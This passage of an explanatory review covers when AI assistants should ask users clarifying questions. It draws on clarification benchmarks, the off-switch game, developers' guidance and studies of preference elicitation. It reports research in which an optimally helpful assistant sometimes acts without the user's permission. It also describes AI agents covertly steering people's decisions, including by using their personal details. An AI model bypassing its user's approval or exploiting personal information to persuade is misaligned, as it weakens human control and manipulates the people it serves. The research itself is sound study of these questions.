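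Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at a shared set of 146 ambiguous points:

| What the agent did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Repeated searching did not remove the need to ask. A search can show that two films fit the description, but not which one the user has in mind. A success rate near 50% is roughly what choosing at random between two candidates would give.

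The agents chose when to keep searching and may have done so mainly at the harder points, so the small difference between the two kinds of guessing doesn't show that searching made things worse. Asking had a much larger advantage, at least 29 percentage points for every model, which is difficult to explain in the same way. That advantage would probably be smaller with real operators, who don't always have a decisive clue ready.

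Searching was still essential, since the overall accuracy of the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, fell from 43.1% to 2.4% without it. The agents needed to search for the candidates and then ask the user to choose between them, but they seldom asked. Even the model that asked most often requested clarification less than once per question on average. Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 0.07 requests per question, although 95% of its requests were good. Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised their average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%.

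For the sales report, the assistant should probably check the database's notes first, because one table may be marked there as out of date. But if one table contains orders and the other contains invoices, both are correct, and only the manager knows which the board expects.

### Why a helpful system should consult people

The examples so far assume that the assistant already aims to avoid the operator's losses. Research on *assistance games* examines what follows from that assumption. In these mathematical models, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but the machine starts out unsure what the person wants. The machine has a reason to ask questions even if no rule requires it to, because the answers help it earn the payoff. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base REVOIR on an assistance game.

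The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, applies this reasoning to the decision to let a person intervene. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, restate the game and its main result. A machine is considering an action whose payoff to the person is *u*. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or wait while the person decides. A rational person who knows *u* will allow the action only if *u* is positive. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore

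E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

so waiting is never worse than deciding alone. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of costing 20. Acting without consulting anyone is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person will block the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 6 is the value of the information that the person's decision provides. If the machine were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

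This result assumes that the person makes no mistakes, knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and can be consulted without any downside. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results fail if consulting the person has a downside. Garber and colleagues examine what happens when the person and the machine each know something the other does not, which is the usual situation for an AI assistant.

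In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
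| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks for permission but cannot tell the user which code it has. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because approving would lose 1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should approve and gain 2 on average. Half of users have each version, so the overall average is 1. The assistant can do better by running the version 1.0 code without permission, since the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and asking only about the version 2.0 code. The average payoff is then

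(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

This is the best that the two can do under the rules of the game, so even a perfectly helpful assistant would sometimes bypass the user. A designer who wants the user to approve every deletion has to accept an average payoff 0.75 lower. That might well be worthwhile, because the payoffs don't include the benefit of keeping people in control of assistants that are not perfectly helpful.

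The example also supports asking better questions. "Shall I go ahead?" is a poor question when the user doesn't know what the assistant is about to do. If the assistant instead asked "Which version do you have?", it could run the code only when it matched the user's version, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Telling the user which code it had would work equally well. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone.

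Garber and colleagues show that when the person has more information, or the assistant has less, the best strategy can be for the assistant to consult the person less often. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect, although it never lowers the best achievable payoff. Designers therefore can't assume that an assistant will defer more to better-informed people.

### What developers tell their models

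Developers' written guidance sets no thresholds for asking. In its Model Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles a check on the value of information, because an answer has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever it assumed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives more weight to the drawbacks of asking, since it treats needless questions as a fault. Claude would also have to infer many of the unstated preferences it should respect under the constitution. Stating assumptions, an OpenAI guideline that thezvi lists, is another way to avoid interruptions.

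The two documents are compatible, and both would probably allow the finance manager's assistant either to ask about the sales tables or to pick one and say so. Neither specifies how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the assistant should ask. A single threshold would make little sense in documents that cover everything from recipes to databases, because the threshold in the sales example ranged from below 0.1% to 50% depending on how serious a mistake would be.

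Operators are better placed to set a threshold because they know what their time is worth and which mistakes they can easily undo. The finance manager could tell the assistant to ask before it changes any data or sends anything outside the firm, and otherwise to note its assumptions at the top of the report. REVOIR can use such preferences directly because it lets the user set how much the burden of reading and answering a question counts against asking it.

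## When during a task to ask

The finance manager's assistant could have asked about the data before opening the database, but it did not yet know that there were two sales tables, and the database's notes might have answered the question. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided such questions by reading the code first. But if the assistant waits until it has drawn the charts, it may have to redraw them.

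Gulati and colleagues express the loss from waiting as an upper limit on what an answer is still worth:

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the whole task that already depends on the missing detail. (The paper defines it as a share of the steps taken so far, but then the value would fall to zero if the first step used the detail, so the whole task makes more sense as the denominator.) In the earlier calculation, knowing the right sales table was worth 18 minutes at the start, and asking took 5. If the report takes 20 steps and 12 already use the guessed table, the answer is worth at most 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 minutes. Once 15 steps use it, the answer is worth at most 4.5 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to ask.

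The limit holds only if the agent cannot undo its earlier steps. It cannot unsend an email, for example, but if it can rebuild the report from the other table in two minutes, it still gains most of the 18 minutes from a late answer.

### How quickly an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues expected clarification of a missing goal to lose its value fastest as a task proceeds, because nearly every step depends on what the agent is trying to produce. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, and an agent can sometimes find the source itself.

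To test this, the researchers took 84 tasks from the LHAW collection that had missing details and prevented the agents from asking for them. They inserted the missing detail as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, some agents had full instructions from the start and others never received the detail. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

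The table gives results for two of the three sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software. Each case pairs a task with a model, and a score of 0.78 means that in 78% of cases, at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing (cases) | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
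|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
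| SWE-Bench Pro: context (12) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In the first row, agents that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as those with full instructions, but by 70% the information no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted CSV, which opens in a spreadsheet, but the models chose JSON, a format for programs, until told otherwise. Agents told at 10% produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five steps, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. Converting the file would presumably have taken little work, so these failures may partly reflect how badly agents handle late corrections.

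Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful longer than information about the goal, until about halfway through a task. Their figures support this only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing input raised the success rate by 0.13 when it came 10% of the way through the task, but by only 0.03 at 30% and 50%. The gain at 50% is tiny, though it is a larger share of the original benefit than information about the goal retained at that point. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about the goal helped more than late information about inputs.

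The paper's abstract also claims that clarification of any kind after the middle of a task is worse than none. This is not true in general. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four kinds of information still helped when provided 90% of the way through the task, including constraints (0.68, against 0.56 without clarification). On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal late made practically no difference. Clarifying the input late scored 0.08 lower than no clarification, but that is about two cases out of 28.

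With so few cases, much of the table could be due to chance. Agents missing context on SWE-Bench Pro even did better than agents with full instructions, which makes no sense unless it was chance. Some of the software repairs took only one step, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would make timing seem less important than it is. On the third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, agents mostly failed even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a reliable benefit only from supplying missing goals and constraints that were critical to success, and only up to 30% of the way through the task.

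It is still reasonable to ask early about anything that affects the whole task. But an agent that finds out late that it lacks information should not take this experiment as a reason to stay silent, especially if it can revise its work.

### When agents actually ask

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so the sessions were unscripted only in a limited sense, and it is more surprising that Gemini never asked.

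Gulati and colleagues say that no model asked at the best time, but they cannot show that the delay did any harm on these tasks, where supplying a missing goal early had not measurably helped. Claude also succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions against 3%) although it asked later and less often. Claude may have asked better questions, or some other difference between the models may explain the result.

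Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks became more complex it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), while more experienced people did so in about 9%. The more experienced people also approved its actions automatically more often, so they seem to have switched from checking each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

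Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 stops of each kind. The commonest were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
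| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. The agent could have asked for some of this information, but the category also includes mistakes, not all of which a question would have prevented. Users interrupted much less often because they had changed their minds. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, and that product features affect how often it stops.

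The results were less favourable in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of logs from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. People also objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than in Anthropic's data. The two studies had different groups of users and may have defined a stop differently. For example, a request for test results or approval might count in only one study.

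Correcting an agent afterwards wastes little time when it has worked for less than a minute. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in the public logs. But Anthropic found that the longest turn in a thousand had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and a wrong guess at the start of such a turn could waste most of it.

### What an interruption costs the operator

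The best moment to ask also depends on the operator, who is usually in the middle of something too. Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and just as well, but with more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010) contradicts those findings on both time and stress. Any single figure for the minutes lost to an interruption is therefore hard to defend, and the 5 minutes in the sales example is only an illustration.

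Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* measured how interruptions at different points in a task affected people's performance and emotional state. Later research, reviewed in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), identified natural breakpoints when interruptions are least disruptive.

An agent rarely knows when its operator has reached such a point. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 11 described switching to other work while an agent ran. They could not tell whether the agent would take seconds or an hour, or whether it would need them. A question at the start reaches the operator while they are still thinking about the task, but one ten minutes later may interrupt something else.

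One research team built a side panel that shows an agent's decisions as it works, so that people can correct them without waiting for a question. In a study with 16 participants, people switched away less and noticed details they had left out of their instructions. They also reported more mental effort, partly because they had to relate the panel's suggestions to the main conversation.

Another approach is to limit the number of interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on eight models with simulated users in customer service and shopping. Each question counted as 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

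| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that agents with these limits kept 86% to 94% of their overall score. But agents that could not ask at all earned much of that score too, so the last column is a better measure of what agents lost because of the limits.

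In the same study, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. They usually found the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring, while the questions' word count hardly mattered. The annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted at work, but the result suggests that one long message with several useful questions may bother people less than a short, needless one.

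### One round of questions or several

Models differ in whether they group their questions. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message and needed about 1.5 turns to clarify a coding request. Qwen2.5-Coder needed about 2.4, often because it asked about one detail, waited for the answer and only then identified another gap. Grouping gives the person more to read at once but causes fewer delays. Grouping works badly when one answer determines the next question, as in Huang and colleagues' medical problems.

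Asking a batch of questions too early is also a mistake. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues flag an agent that asks three or more questions in the first 10% of a task without looking at anything first, as well as one that asks a question after it needed the answer.

The planning modes in many coding tools are a compromise. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in Claude Code's version the agent reads files and explores but normally makes no edits until the operator approves a plan, which should list any decisions still left to people. So the agent can look for answers before asking, without having built anything on a guess.

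In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a planning mode for spreadsheets at Microsoft. Twenty-four people each did two tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film from a dataset, one with planning and one without. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With planning, they gave 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it. They preferred planning on most measures, but it took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8) and the finished spreadsheets were much the same. The tasks were short and people could easily fix a budget they disliked, so the early questions could prevent little late rework.

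Asking early made a much larger difference in bigger projects. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 100 pieces of software for a simulated client, based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. When agents asked all their questions before writing any code, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39%. When they could also ask while coding, those figures fell to 26% and 13%.

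Oddly, an extra opportunity to ask made the agents perform worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, and the agents also described the requirements less accurately afterwards. The researchers compared the two arrangements only on these two models, which are among the weaker ones they tested, and better models may cope with changes more easily. The result also doesn't favour a single questionnaire, because agents in the more successful arrangement inspected the files and used each answer to choose the next question.

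The early conversation did not uncover everything either. When Li and colleagues supplied the complete requirements, the same two models completed 75% and 71% of the projects. In the real conversations the jobs were based on, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later.

For the sales report, once the assistant has checked the database but before it calculates anything, it should probably ask in one message which table to use and whether to subtract refunds. If it discovers halfway through that the October figures are incomplete, it can finish the sections that don't use them and then ask about October. It can then record the answer and replace the earlier assumption everywhere in the report.

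## Eliciting preferences

An operator may not have a preference until the assistant asks about it. If the assistant asks whether the report should open with the weak October or with the good quarter as a whole, the finance manager may never have thought about it, and may form a view only while typing the reply. A question about which month the financial year starts in is different, because the answer is already settled and any colleague could confirm it.

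Psychologists call preferences of this kind *constructed*. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out an answer when someone asks, and that the way of asking affects the answer. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had published early evidence for this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who consulted a fixed ranking would have favoured the same bet both times.

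Rewording a question may change the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, includes a small test of this. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two requests from 1 to 100, with each request worded in two ways that had the same meaning. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one request. The test is too small to show how common such shifts are.

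Answers also vary over time. Financial advisers usually ask clients how much risk they will accept. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Nandi, 2026) reports that 41% of households in a US panel answered differently two years later. Their circumstances may have changed by then, but in a laboratory a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0–10 scale after only six months. When Nandi had seven language models advise 800 real households and changed only the answer about risk, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points.

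Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of their recommendations more stable, but it also moved the recommendations for cautious clients towards a generic middle. Clients unwilling to take any risk were advised to hold 22% stocks instead of 4%. Asking one clarifying question worked much better. If the client then corrected the answer, the swing shrank from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a change. The test shows that models can use a correction, but because Nandi scripted the clients' replies, it doesn't show whether real clients would offer one. It is probably worth confirming a preference when a lot of money depends on it, but there is no need to ask twice for a simple fact such as the start of the financial year.

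### Ways of asking

An assistant can ask about preferences in several formats:

| Format | In the sales report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free description | "Describe how you like your reports." | The manager leaves out cases that don't come to mind |
| Labelled examples | The manager marks ten old reports as good or bad | The labels don't explain what was good about them |
| Choice between two options | "A breakdown by region, or one page of totals?" | Each answer reveals little, and the manager may like neither |
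| Open question about a borderline case | "One region missed its target by 1%. How should the summary treat it?" | The manager needs more time to answer, and software can't easily score the reply |

Most current work on having language models conduct this interview follows *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which proposed *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. In GATE, a model writes its own questions, adapts them to earlier answers, and uses the transcript to predict what the person would want in new cases. In the three versions tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge.

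The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles people wanted to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a form should accept. Each participant spent five minutes with one method and then judged a set of test cases. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences, and some in the article task labelled existing news articles. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's judgements, and how quickly this rose during the five minutes.

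GATE did better than written descriptions in most comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the one about stealing bread. In the article task, open-ended questions clearly beat labelling. Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

Predictions about email addresses seemed slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. This may be noise, but some people also described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The person had presumably not thought of universities until an example came up, which is a good reason to ask about borderline cases.

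However, the experiment treats people's later judgements as their true preferences. If people construct preferences as they answer, a quick judgement of an example may not be more genuine than a considered rule. The scoring also favours methods that resemble the test. In the email address task, only one version of GATE clearly did better than asking nothing. In that version, people judged example addresses, which is also what the test asked them to do.

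### Learning from one choice

Choices between two options are useful partly because the mathematics is simple. Let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be the utilities of two options, meaning how much the person values each. A common model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that the person picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

The probability of choosing A is 50% if the utilities are equal, 88% if A's is higher by 2, and 98% if A's is higher by 4. So the formula allows for people who sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the utilities are close.

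Suppose the assistant offers the manager a breakdown by region (A) or a page of totals (B), and considers two hypotheses about the manager equally likely:

| Hypothesis | *u*(A) | *u*(B) | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager likes detail | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| The manager likes brevity | 0 | 1 | 27% |

The manager chooses the breakdown. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the manager likes detail is now

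(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 77%

One answer has raised the assistant's probability from 50% to 77%. It can't be certain, because a manager who likes brevity would still pick the breakdown about a quarter of the time. If the assistant had asked the manager to choose between two fonts, and both hypotheses predicted the same choice, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

Repeating the question would lead to another case of correlation neglect. The formula would treat a second vote for the breakdown as new evidence and raise the probability to 91%, but a manager who remembers the first answer will probably just give it again.

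Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that combines this kind of updating with a language model. They tested it on news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might affect what someone wants to read, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The system then describes each person by ten weights, *θ*₁ to *θ*₁₀, and adds up the weighted features *φ* of an article *x* to get its utility:

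*u*(*x*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*₁₀*φ*₁₀(*x*)

OPEN considers a large sample of possible sets of weights, rather than the two hypotheses in the manager example. It looks for the pair of options, each with two of the ten features, that has the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this pair into an ordinary question and invents an example article for each option. After the answer, the system raises the probability of the sets that predicted it, draws a new sample around them, and chooses the next pair.

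About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. OPEN learned their preferences faster than the alternatives. Given the same questions and answers, its weights also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did. The language model was still essential for wording the questions. People who had to interpret the lists of features themselves did significantly worse, and one said they were "thoroughly confused".

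OPEN's advantage seems to come from the updating rather than the two-option format, because open-ended questions worked far better than two-option ones when GPT-4 made the predictions. OPEN's calculation can't use open-ended answers, so Handa and colleagues suggest adapting it to accept them. Models have improved much since GPT-4, and a current one might keep track of someone's tastes well enough to reduce OPEN's advantage.

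Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking can't show that science matters five times as much to someone as politics, and few people could give such a number themselves. Similarly, an operator who writes "accuracy first, then brevity" in an instruction file doesn't tell the assistant how many extra pages a little more accuracy is worth.

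### Inferring preferences from behaviour

The same formula works on choices that people make anyway, so an assistant can observe them without interrupting anyone. Online shops have long used *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what people with similar histories chose. But a click doesn't show why someone made a choice.

*A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, compares reviews with clicks as evidence of people's preferences, using six datasets from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. With no further training, GPT-5 used a person's past reviews and descriptions of the items on offer to predict their choices about as well as collaborative filtering trained on roughly a million interactions. Collaborative filtering did better when it had more interactions to train on, and combining reviews and clicks did best. The paper suggests that reviews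 help because they discuss characteristics that many items share, whereas a click concerns only one item.

An office assistant has perhaps a few hundred observations of one manager, so the manager's own words should be especially valuable. But the reviews came from people who had used a product and chose to give an opinion. A manager's answer to a hypothetical question may be a worse guide to their preferences.

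An edit shows exactly what the operator wanted changed, but not necessarily why. If a manager deletes a pie chart from a report, the manager may dislike pie charts, need the space, have found a mistake in the chart, or know that the board has already seen it. These reasons all explain the deletion about equally well, so by Bayes' rule the deletion barely changes their relative probabilities. The assistant therefore learns almost nothing about whether the manager will want the next chart.

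A written correction such as "shorter, please" usually reveals a little more of the reason. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that learns from such follow-up messages without retraining the model. It assumes that people mostly step in to get a reply they expect to like better, so each message should push the model's internal representation roughly in the direction they want. A single push is noisy, because the model may misunderstand the message or the person may be moving on to the next task. *UPSHIFT* hypothesizes that the noise cancels over many messages and a stable direction remains.

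However, averaging can't correct a consistent misreading. The manager might delete the pie chart every quarter because the board's template has no room for it. An assistant that learned to avoid pie charts would also leave them out of a sales presentation where the manager wanted one. It would be safer for the assistant to ask about the pattern, "You've removed the pie chart again. Should I leave pie charts out of board reports only, or out of everything?"

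### When circumstances change

An assistant that remembers a person's preference for months can keep acting on it after it has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic discussion and then becomes a chief executive. She now wants direct frameworks but never says so.

To test for this, the researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned the events without stating the new preferences. A model then had to choose which of five replies best suited the user. When a preference had changed, one of the replies matched the old preference.

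All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. They also chose the outdated option more often than if their mistakes had been spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all questions right. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so they had not simply lost the information in a long history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

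The low scores make the problem look worse than it is. The researchers kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. A language model also invented the new preferences, and someone who becomes a chief executive doesn't necessarily start to prefer direct frameworks. Unless a later conversation revealed the new preference, the answers to some questions may have been impossible to infer.

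Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of a more recent study, reports that nine models answered 27,720 items. The models were almost always right when a user stated a change outright, but only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time when an event implied it. People were right about implied changes 93.3% of the time. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem, and models that correctly worked out what an event meant were no more likely to act on it.

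According to Barlark, accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. But the models then began to override preferences users had stated explicitly. So a developer can't fix the problem just by making a model readier to revise its beliefs about the user.

Most events don't change preferences much. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, participants rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be the ordinary inconsistency Nandi describes. An assistant would therefore usually be wrong to assume a large change after an event, but it would miss the changes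 that matter if it never considered one. Asking "Now that you're running the company, do you still want me to argue the other side?" takes a few seconds and avoids both mistakes.

A stored preference can also be up to date and still not apply to the question. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 decisions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. With an irrelevant note in memory, the models almost never made the choice for the user. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini named an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33%, and the other three models in 3% to 15%. Somebody who asked for shorter replies probably did not want the assistant to choose their insurance. A record of what the person was working on when they stated a preference would help an assistant recognise when it was applying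 the preference too broadly.

### The influence that personal information gives

An assistant that knows someone's income, family and values can fit its advice to them, but it can also use those details to make any advice more persuasive. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this with 240 people, who ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI based on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that had no single correct ranking.

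The researchers assigned in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, rotating through all six possible orders. For half of the participants, the AI also tied every reply to facts about the person, such as their job, age, household or income, without changing the ranking or the evidence. Separately, for half of the participants, the AI matched its writing style to their personality.

Among people who received the personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The personal arguments roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions. The personal details can't have improved the AI's advice, because it would have used them to defend any of the six rankings. People did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent when it used these details, so satisfaction scores would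 not have revealed the effect.

Assistants can sway people without any personal information about them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, picked by coin flip. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, only 15% of them mentioned the agent in any answer.

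*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Kalla randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla argues that the danger to democracy is smaller than surveys suggest, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. But someone who asks an assistant which stock to buy has started one voluntarily, so this is less reassuring about advice.

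Li, Tamkin and colleagues also found no sign that being interviewed by a model shifted people's preferences. But they compared the share of people who said yes to each test question with and without an interview, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The same kind of comparison could have missed the effect on stock rankings, because the AI argued for different orders with different people.

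Rahman and colleagues propose making the AI's goals and its use of personal information visible, giving users control over personalisation, and measuring changes in decisions as well as users' ratings. Their results cast some doubt on visibility as a remedy, because participants noticed the personalisation and reported that it had influenced them more, but it still swayed them. Control seems more promising, since a user could have the assistant give its recommendation before it learns anything personal and then see how the recommendation changes.

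The rule about the value of information provides another check. If an assistant asks about a client's household and occupation but would recommend the same stock whatever the answers, it did not need to ask, and the client should wonder why it did.

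## What people leave out of their answers, and how to design the channel

Even a well-chosen question may get an incomplete answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that need facts from a person to make a plan. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records, while the operator has a few notes about facts that appear in neither. In one task, the records give 11:40 as the latest time for vehicle 1 to return to the depot, but today it has to be back by 10:00.

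Tang and colleagues chose planning problems because optimisation software can calculate how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The *regret* of a hidden fact is the loss of the safest plan open to an agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true)

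A fact can lower the best possible profit and still have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, a new price for glucose syrup lowers that profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so there was no need to ask about the price. A new price for maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

Many of the notes are *twins*, which sound as important as a relevant fact but have zero regret. For example, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without that limit. An agent that asks about everything should learn both vehicles' return times equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1's return time.

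Not knowing a fact can do harm even when the regret for it is low. Once the agent knows the other facts in the vehicle task, the regret for vehicle 1's early return is only 0.007, because a plan that allows for it is 0.7% longer. But the agent will choose that plan only if it considers that the vehicle might return early. If it trusts the records, it may send out a plan that nobody can carry out.

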